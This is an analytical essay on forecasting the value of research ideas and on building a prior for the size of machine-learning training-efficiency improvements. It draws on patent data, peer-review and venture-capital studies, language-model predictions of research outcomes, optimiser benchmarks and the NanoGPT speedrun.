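If research teams could foresee which inventions would be valuable, they would presumably work harder on those. Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen (2011), in *The Determinants of the Private Value of Patented Inventions*, found that 1 percent more research time is associated with only about 0.04 percent more value per patent. At that rate, a patent that took ten times the effort would be worth about 10 percent more. Effort was more strongly linked to the number of technically connected patents, which rose by about 0.2 percent for each extra 1 percent of research time. Teams may respond to a promising invention by filing more patents around it, so the weak link with value per patent doesn't rule out some foresight.

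### Scores from expert reviewers

Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) read detailed proposals, so they should be able to predict success better than a count of patent claims does. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-analysed data that Danielle Li and Leila Agha had assembled on grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Each proposal has a percentile score, and lower is better.

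Li and Agha had concluded that the scores predict how successful the research will be. Among applicants with similar records, grants that scored about 10 points worse received 15 percent fewer citations and produced 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent. The scores were therefore somewhat better at predicting rare successes than total citations. All the grants in the comparison were funded, so whether applicants got the money can't explain the result.

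Fang and colleagues kept the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. In this group, the scores explained about 1 percent of the variance in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half has a better score than one picked from the less-cited half only about 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

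These results are compatible because a small average difference is easy to detect across so many grants, even if it is little help in predicting how any one of them will do. Grants that scored 10 points better received about 96 more citations on average, but predictions from the score were typically off by about 600. Both analyses also found that scores distinguish between grants best at the very top. Fang and colleagues found significantly more citations for grants scoring 2 or better, but no clear differences between neighbouring scores from 3 to 20.

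Conference reviewers have an easier task, because they see finished papers. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the first committee accepted 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and the second accepted only 22 of those 43. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that a new committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

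Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' quality score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. A separate score for potential impact had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clarity also attracts citations.

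They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22 between quality score and citations. They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Even so, only two accepted papers had more citations than the most-cited rejected paper.

Selection explains part of the difference. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation even if reviewers judge good and bad papers equally well. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The measured 0.05 is about two standard errors below that, so reviewers probably find strong papers harder to rank, but the evidence is weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

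### Scores from investors

The scores that partners at one successful venture-capital firm gave start-ups when they first invested barely predicted returns, even though having money at stake might make investors more careful. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports a correlation of 0.1 between these scores and the eventual return multiple. Start-ups that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed.

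Picking the right start-ups mattered a great deal, because among American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009, 6 percent brought in about half of the gross returns. But the scores cover only start-ups the firm funded. The partners may have been much better at spotting hopeless start-ups than at picking out the best, as the NeurIPS reviewers seem to have been with papers.

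The next table applies the formula from the start of this section to a case that scores two standard deviations above average, again with σ = 2. The last column doesn't depend on σ, and would be 1 percent if the prediction were useless.

| Prediction | Correlation | Median value relative to all cases | Chance of being in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four patent traits | 0.16 | 1.9 | 2.1% |
| Patent traits plus country, technology and class | 0.34 | 3.8 | 4.0% |
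| NIH scores of 20 or better | 0.09 | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| NeurIPS quality score, accepted papers | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| NeurIPS quality score, rejected papers | 0.22 | 2.4 | 2.7% |
| NeurIPS reviewer confidence, accepted papers | 0.25 | 2.7 | 3.0% |
| Venture-capital partners' score | 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.6% |

The figures are rough. The NIH correlation is for citation counts rather than their logarithms, for example, and a bell curve can't capture the unusually good results of grants with scores of 2 or better. But none of these predictions would narrow a prior much, since even a correlation of 0.34 reduces σ only from 2 to 1.88.

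If a laboratory's scores for its ideas had a correlation of 0.1 with their actual value, running only the best-scoring tenth would catch about 15 percent of the most valuable 1 percent of ideas, compared with 10 percent if it chose at random. Selection this weak would hardly change the sizes of the improvements the laboratory found.

### Waiting for early results

Forecasts improve once there are results to look at. In Pakes's renewal models, patent owners appear to have little left to learn about a patent's value after three or four years. By then, though, they have already made the invention and paid to protect it.

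Early citations similarly help predict a paper's later citations. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) describes each paper by three numbers: how attractive it is relative to other papers, how soon its citations peak and how slowly they fade. It estimates these from the first five years of citations and then projects later citations. Of physics papers from the 1960s, 93.5 percent still had citation counts within the predicted range 25 years later.

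Predicting a range is easier when the range is wide, and the method has most trouble with the papers that matter most here. In the model, a paper's lifetime citations are

30 × (e^λ − 1),

where λ is its relative attractiveness. A paper with a λ of 3 will receive 573 citations, and one with a λ of 3.3 will receive 783. A 10 percent error in λ therefore becomes a 37 percent error in citations, and the same percentage error in λ does less damage for an obscure paper. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, argue that the derivation of this formula contains a mistake, although that wouldn't change how well the fitted curves matched the data.

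Wang and colleagues also found that early and later citations correlate for most papers, but not for the most highly cited ones. They think this is because a discovery that departs further from accepted ideas takes longer to be recognized. Forecasts based on early citations will therefore miss some of the most important papers.

Investors deal with the same uncertainty by paying for a small test before they fund a whole project. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. Funding it outright loses $10 on average. Suppose a test passes one project in ten, and those that pass have a 10 percent chance of success. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after its $110 cost. Since only one in ten passes, the investor should be willing to pay up to $89 to test each project. If the test is cheap and accurate enough,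 the investor can make money from these projects without recognising the good ones beforehand.

### Choosing between two machine-learning ideas

Language models might find patterns in past research that human reviewers miss. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safety training. A system then had to predict which idea in each pair did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

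Their system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they had trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that searched for related papers. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did little better than guessing, though current models might do better.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4 percent, while groups of five experts, voting by majority, scored 48.9 percent. A team of the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 60 percent.

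The 77 percent figure probably overstates how well the system would do with a laboratory's untested ideas. Each pair came from a single published paper, and authors usually publish when their own method wins, so the system could often get the answer right just by recognising the authors' method. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues checked for several such shortcuts. Accuracy barely changed when the older idea was the winner, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. The system slightly favoured longer and more complicated ideas.

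A better test used unpublished ideas that researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system compared each new idea with its baseline and picked the better one in 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

If predictions and results follow bell curves, an accuracy of 63.6 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, higher than any in the table. A laboratory that tested only the tenth of its ideas with the highest predicted scores would find about 42 percent of its best 1 percent. But this conversion assumes that the system recognises large differences as well as its accuracy at picking winners implies, which nobody has tested. The data count a narrow win the same as a tenfold cut in compute.

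*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to smaller, 8-billion-parameter models and to pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It also begins by training the models to pick the winner of each pair, not to predict the size of the gain. For a prior over g, a useful test would compare a model's estimates of the gain with measured gains.

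### Why the best result in a trial is usually too good

A laboratory can also test its ideas on small models, but the gains it measures are often too high, as research on optimisers illustrates.

Most developers of language models use the optimiser AdamW, and papers proposing alternatives commonly claim that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no single change improved the result much, then calculated how much more data AdamW would need to match each alternative's final loss.

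When the optimisers were tuned equally, the largest speedup was about 1.4-fold. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so an author who used that recipe as the baseline could report a twofold gain for an optimiser no better than AdamW. On a log scale, a 1.4-fold gain is about half as large as a twofold gain.

Luck also inflates results. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 methods whose true log gains average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each measurement has a random error with the same standard deviation. The best result will typically be a log gain of about 0.18, or a 1.19-fold gain. Half of the variation in the results is error, so that method's true log gain is about 0.09 on average, or a 1.09-fold gain.

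This overestimate is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Noisier trials make it larger. If the random error doubles, the best measured result rises to about 1.32-fold, while the true gain of the method that produced it falls to about 1.06-fold.

How much to discount a result depends on the tail of the prior. In the example, true log gains follow a bell curve, so the laboratory should halve every result. A measured twofold gain would then be a 1.4-fold gain on average. If log gains instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ, as in Kortum's model, the best estimate for a large result is

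x − θs²,

where x is the measured log gain and s is the standard deviation of the error. The laboratory subtracts a fixed amount instead of taking off a fixed percentage. With a mean log gain of 0.05 (θ = 20) and an error of 0.05, that amount is 0.05, and a measured twofold gain becomes 1.9-fold. So a forecaster who believes that large improvements are fairly common should take a surprisingly large result much more seriously than one who doesn't.

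Repeating the winner's trial removes the luck, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. It doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline, which would give the new method the same unfair advantage every time.

### Gains that small trials miss

Even an accurate small trial can mislead if the gain changes with scale. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the best optimisers over AdamW fell from about 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, these optimisers no longer produced better average benchmark scores. From fitted curves, the researchers predict that Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT contest, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters when trained on the usual amount of data for that size.

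That prediction goes well beyond the sizes they tested, and the much larger Kimi K2 uses a variant of Muon. The ranking also changes with other settings. Muon was best for the smaller models at the usual amount of data, but two other optimisers, Soap and Kron, overtook it with eight times as much data. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below some optimisers that it beat in their own tests, and suspect that the other study's smaller batches explain most of the difference. Stopping a trial early can also reverse the ranking, because optimisers that improve fastest at first sometimes level off sooner.

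Laboratories can also make the opposite mistake after a small trial and reject a method whose gain grows with compute, as the transformer's did. For example, a laboratory that tested a method only at 10^17 operations and found a g of 0.9 would reject it. But if g grows as compute to the power 0.1, the method breaks even at about 3 × 10^17 operations and reaches a gain of 2.8 at 10^22.

Mistakes of this kind make testing much less valuable. In the example from Kerr and colleagues, the investor's test would be worth $39 instead of $89 if it still passed one project in ten but missed half of the good ones. Such mistakes also affect which improvements a forecaster can observe. If laboratories choose methods by their performance in small runs, the methods that reach large runs will mostly be those that help in small ones, and the record of past improvements will contain too few methods whose gains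 grow with scale.

Testing at two sizes improves the prediction. If the laboratory also ran the imaginary method at 10^19 operations, it would find a gain of 1.43, and extending the line through both results would give the correct 2.8 at 10^22. If each measured log gain had an error of 0.05, the extrapolated log gain would have an error of about 0.15, which is small compared with its value of 1.05. The larger trial would use a thousandth of the final run's compute. But the calculation assumes that the gain keeps growing at the same rate over the next factor of 1,000 in compute, and the two trials can't confirm this.

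## Assembling and testing a prior for the size of the next improvement

Small trials can overstate or miss a method's gain, so a laboratory still needs a prior after running them. Building the prior takes six steps.

1. Define what counts as one improvement, for example a change that a developer could adopt on its own.
2. Fix the compute budget and the baseline, such as a well-tuned version of the best current recipe at 10^22 operations.
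3. Choose a reference class.
4. Choose a distribution for the log gain.
5. Set a floor, below which a change doesn't count, and a ceiling.
6. Check the result against cases that played no part in the fit.

The choice of floor can remove most of the cases. Of the 16 contest changes in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, only five saved at least 1.8 seconds, which was 1 percent of the record when it stood at 180 seconds. Ten saved at least 1.4 seconds, which was 1 percent when the record stood at 140 seconds. All 16 meet a floor of 0.2 percent.

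### Comparing the reference classes

| Reference class | Evidence on size | Which cases it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Tail index of money value mostly below 1 | Granted patents, often only renewed or licensed ones |
| Papers | Tail index of citations around 2 | Published papers |
| Textbook algorithms | 163 improvements in 113 families | Exact algorithms that scale better than earlier ones |
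| Historical technologies | Large jumps in 1.4% of data points | Mostly trends that someone suspected of jumping |

Patent values vary partly because markets vary, and citations measure attention, so neither directly measures the size of a technical improvement. Computer science has more direct evidence. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set that solves the same problem, such as sorting a list. Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all, and 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average.

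Sherry and Thompson count a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case time complexity, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the input, n. One of their examples is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first solution took about n³ operations, and later ones took n², n log n and finally n. For a list of a million numbers, these three steps cut the number of operations by factors of 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20. For a list of a thousand, the factors are 1,000, 100 and 10.

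Under this rule, an algorithm that is twice as fast at every input size does not count as an improvement. Most of the measured changes to language models would not count either, but the transformer would, because its advantage grows with scale. This reference class can therefore help only with the rare, scale-dependent gains. The families contain eight algorithms on average, so about 790 algorithms came after the first in their family. Of those, 163, or about one in five, lowered the complexity. That fraction is surely too high for training methods, because textbooks and papers leave out most minor adjustments.

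The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate. These jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points but 16 percent of progress on a log scale. Taken at face value, these two averages imply that a jump was about 13 times as large as an ordinary step. If log gains followed an exponential distribution, the largest 1.4 percent of steps would make up only 7 percent of the total, so these trends have a heavier tail than an exponential.

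The 1.4 percent can't serve as the chance that a single improvement is large. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump. Each step in the data may also combine many improvements, since Grace's rate of 0.001 large jumps per trend per year implies roughly one data point every 14 years.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes large gains look small when a field moves quickly. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was about 400 years ahead of its trend. Gundlach and colleagues now put the transformer's gain at about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017. If training efficiency was growing 2.83-fold a year, as Ho estimated, that gain equals only 4.2 years of progress, well below the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. If the trend before the transformer was only 1.5-fold a year, the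 same gain equals 10.7 years.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them had had a big jump, and guessed that about four, or 8 percent of the sample, would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust one, compared with 32 percent of the trends in AI Impacts' survey. For a technology that jumps at all, the author estimates about a 1 percent chance of a jump each year, which would be one improvement in 2,000 in a field with 20 improvements a year. For AI, the author raises the estimates to a 30 percent chance of ever jumping and 2 percent a year if it does, but admits that this adjustment isn't principled.

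None of these sources gives the distribution of ordinary steps, and Grace lists it among the open questions. The scale of a prior for training methods therefore has to come from measured machine-learning gains.

### Log gains with a patent-like tail

If every improvement affects the same spending and the price elasticity of demand is 1, an improvement's value is proportional to its log gain. A forecaster might then give log gains the tail index of 0.7 that is typical of royalties, ignoring the part of that tail that comes from market size. With a floor of 1 percent, the chance that a log gain exceeds x is

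(0.01/x)^0.7.

A 1.5-fold improvement has a log gain of 0.405, so 7.5 percent of improvements should exceed it. Of the 76 steps in the NanoGPT contest, 5.7 should have exceeded it, but none did. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is about 0.3 percent.

This test is too harsh, because its cutoff of 1.5 lies just above the contest's largest step, 1.47. Three steps were at least 1.4-fold, compared with 6.5 expected under the prior, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. A doubling is a less arbitrary cutoff. The contest had no doublings, compared with 3.9 expected, and the chance of seeing none is 1.8 percent.

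Many of the last 56 steps were also smaller than 1 percent, so they don't belong in a test with a 1 percent floor. The first 20 steps all meet that floor. Under the patent-like prior, the expected number of gains above 1.5-fold among those 20 is 1.5, and the chance of none is 21 percent. The contest is therefore evidence against the patent-like prior, but not enough to reject it.

The prior's largest gains are harder to believe. One improvement in 160 would be at least a millionfold gain, enough to cut a training run from 10^22 operations to 10^16. The largest of 76 steps would typically be a gain of nearly 4,000-fold. Capping gains at 1,000-fold would rule out gains this large, but it would also lower the chance of a tenfold gain from 2.2 to 1.2 percent.

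### Exponential log gains

The exponential distribution fitted to the contest's first 20 steps, which has a mean log gain of 0.137, gives a tenfold gain a probability of e^(−2.30/0.137), or 5 in 100 million. It gives a 77-fold gain a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so a forecaster using this prior could not explain the transformer.

Some of this confidence comes from treating the fitted mean as exact, although 20 steps determine it only roughly. Suppose the forecaster starts by regarding every order of magnitude of θ, the reciprocal of the mean, as equally likely. After the 20 steps, whose log gains add up to 2.73, θ follows a gamma distribution. Averaging e^(−θx) over that distribution gives the chance of a log gain above x as

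(1 + x/2.73)^(−20).

The estimated probability of a tenfold gain is 5 in a million. Allowing for the uncertainty multiplies this by 100, but it is still far too low.

The exponential prior, fitted to the first 20 contest steps, also fails on later ones. If the average had stayed at 0.137, the next 56 steps would have made training about 2,100 times faster, but they made it only 2.1 times faster. Wang reported a June 2026 record with a 3 percent cut. About 80 percent of steps would be at least that large under the fit to the first 20, compared with about 10 percent under a fit to the later 56. A single step can't show which fit is better for the contest today.

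The contest may also be the wrong place to look for an improvement as large as the transformer, because what matters in training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from what matters above 100 billion (METR, 2026).

### Many small gains and a few large ones

A mixture can include both the contest's small steps and the transformer. It needs a distribution for small gains, another for large gains, and a frequency, w, for the large ones.

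The prior models small gains with an exponential distribution whose mean log gain is 0.10, between the averages for the contest's first 20 steps (0.137) and all 76 (0.046). Large gains start at threefold, and their log excess over threefold follows a second exponential distribution. Three cases can set its mean: the transformer at 77-fold, the Chinchilla rule at 3.7-fold, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, though these models also cost much more to run.

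The log excesses are 3.2, 0.2 and 1.2, so the mean is about 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.9. At that mean, 45 percent of large gains are at least tenfold and 11 percent are at least 77-fold. The small gains contribute almost nothing, so the chance that the next improvement is at least tenfold is 0.45 × w.

| Prior | g ≥ 1.5 | g ≥ 2 | g ≥ 10 | No doubling in 76 steps | At least one g ≥ 77 in 100 improvements |
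|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent-like | 7.5% | 5.1% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 76% |
| Exponential | 5.2% | 0.6% | 0.000005% | 62% | 2 in a trillion |
| Mixture, w = 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.13% | 74% | 3% |
| Mixture, w = 1% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.45% | 43% | 11% |
| Mixture, w = 5% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 44% |

The patent-like prior and the mixture with w = 5% give the same chances of a doubling and of a tenfold gain, even though their formulas have little in common. For gains of these sizes, how often large gains occur matters more than the choice of curve. With w = 1%, it is unsurprising that the contest had no doublings, and one gain as large as the transformer's among 100 improvements is unusual but possible.

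The mixture fits worst between its two groups. It predicts that fewer than one improvement in 100 will fall between 1.6-fold and threefold, but three of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues report are in that range (1.67, 1.87 and about 2, though ablations may overstate the first two), and Amodei also reports gains of about twofold. A forecaster who cares about that range should add a middle group or start the large group lower.

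### How often large gains occur

We can estimate w from the number of small improvements. Ho estimates that total progress from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for about 1,300-fold at 2023 budgets, which leaves a factor of 17, or a log gain of 2.83, for the small improvements. If their average log gain was 0.10, there were about 28 of them, and w, the two large improvements' share of the total number, is 7 percent. If the average was 0.013, as in the contest's later steps, there were about 220, and w is 0.9 percent.

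If total progress was only the 3,360-fold that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and small gains averaged 0.10, there were fewer than ten small improvements and w is about 17 percent. Byrnes's figure of another tenfold or so since 2018, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, implies about 23 small improvements, close to the 28 above. The estimates of w differ by a factor of almost 20, mostly because nobody has counted the small gains. They also assume that log gains add, and accounting for the measured overlap between methods would raise the number of small improvements and lower w.

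Even a complete count would leave a lot of uncertainty about w. Suppose researchers knew of exactly 100 improvements, one of them large. If every value of w was equally likely beforehand, the middle 90 percent of the posterior distribution for w would run from 0.35 to 4.6 percent. Across that range, the chance that the next improvement is at least tenfold runs from 0.16 to 2.1 percent.

The assumed size of the transformer's gain matters less for a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 60-fold and of 20 to 50-fold. Using 20 instead of 77 lowers the share of large gains that are at least tenfold from 45 to 34 percent, and using the 2023 value of 352 raises it to 56 percent. The share that are at least hundredfold changes proportionally more, from 4 percent using 20 to 18 percent using 352.

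### The floor, the ceiling and the compute budget

Lowering the floor makes the next improvement less likely to be a large one. In the patent-like prior, a floor of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent cuts the chance of a tenfold gain from 2.2 to 0.44 percent. But five times as many changes then count as improvements, so the expected number of tenfold gains from the same research is unchanged. The same is true of the mixture. If one of 100 improvements is large and the forecaster also counts 400 tiny changes, w falls from 1 to 0.2 percent although the research is the same. Forecasters who use different floors should therefore compare the number of large gains they expect from a given body of work.

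The ceiling has little effect on the mixture's probabilities but a large effect on its average g. With w at 1 percent, average g is 1.25 under a ceiling of 100-fold, 1.46 under 1,000-fold and 1.94 under 10,000-fold. The average log gain stays between 0.121 and 0.125, so it is the safer figure to report.

Changing the compute budget can turn a small improvement into a large one. At 10^20 operations, only the transformer gives more than a threefold gain, but at 2023 budgets the Chinchilla rule does too. If there were about 100 improvements, this second large case doubles w from 1 to 2 percent and raises the chance of a tenfold gain from 0.45 to 0.9 percent. If the higher estimates for mixture-of-experts models are right, they are a third large case, and the chance rises to about 1.3 percent.

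The date of discovery matters for the same reason. Forethought describes a hypothetical method that would give a threefold gain if researchers found it today but a hundredfold gain if they found it later, when budgets were larger. It adds that the methods worth using only at larger budgets could be a richer or poorer set than earlier ones. A value of w estimated from past budgets might therefore be too high or too low for future ones, and more data from small models wouldn't correct it.

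### What would change the estimate

One more large gain would shift the prior much more than one more small gain. After one large case in 100, the average estimate of w is 2.0 percent. If the next improvement is also large, the estimate rises to 2.9 percent, and about 50 small improvements in a row would then bring it back to 2.0 percent. If the next 100 improvements are instead all small, it falls to 1.0 percent. A new case should count as large only if its gain is large when measured against an equally well-tuned old method, at or near the budget the prior is for.

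Better measurements of old methods would also help. If someone found LSTM settings that narrowed the gap with transformers at larger budgets, very large gains would become less plausible, but the plausibility of tenfold gains would not change much. Testing mixture-of-experts models at several budgets against equally well-tuned ordinary transformers could show whether their gains are small or large.

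The most useful data would be a laboratory's full record of the changes it tested, including the small gains and the failures, with each gain measured at two or more compute budgets. The small gains would supply the missing count in the estimate of w. The failures would make it possible to estimate the chance that an untested idea works at all, which none of the three priors includes. Measurements at different budgets would show how many of the apparently small gains grow with compute.
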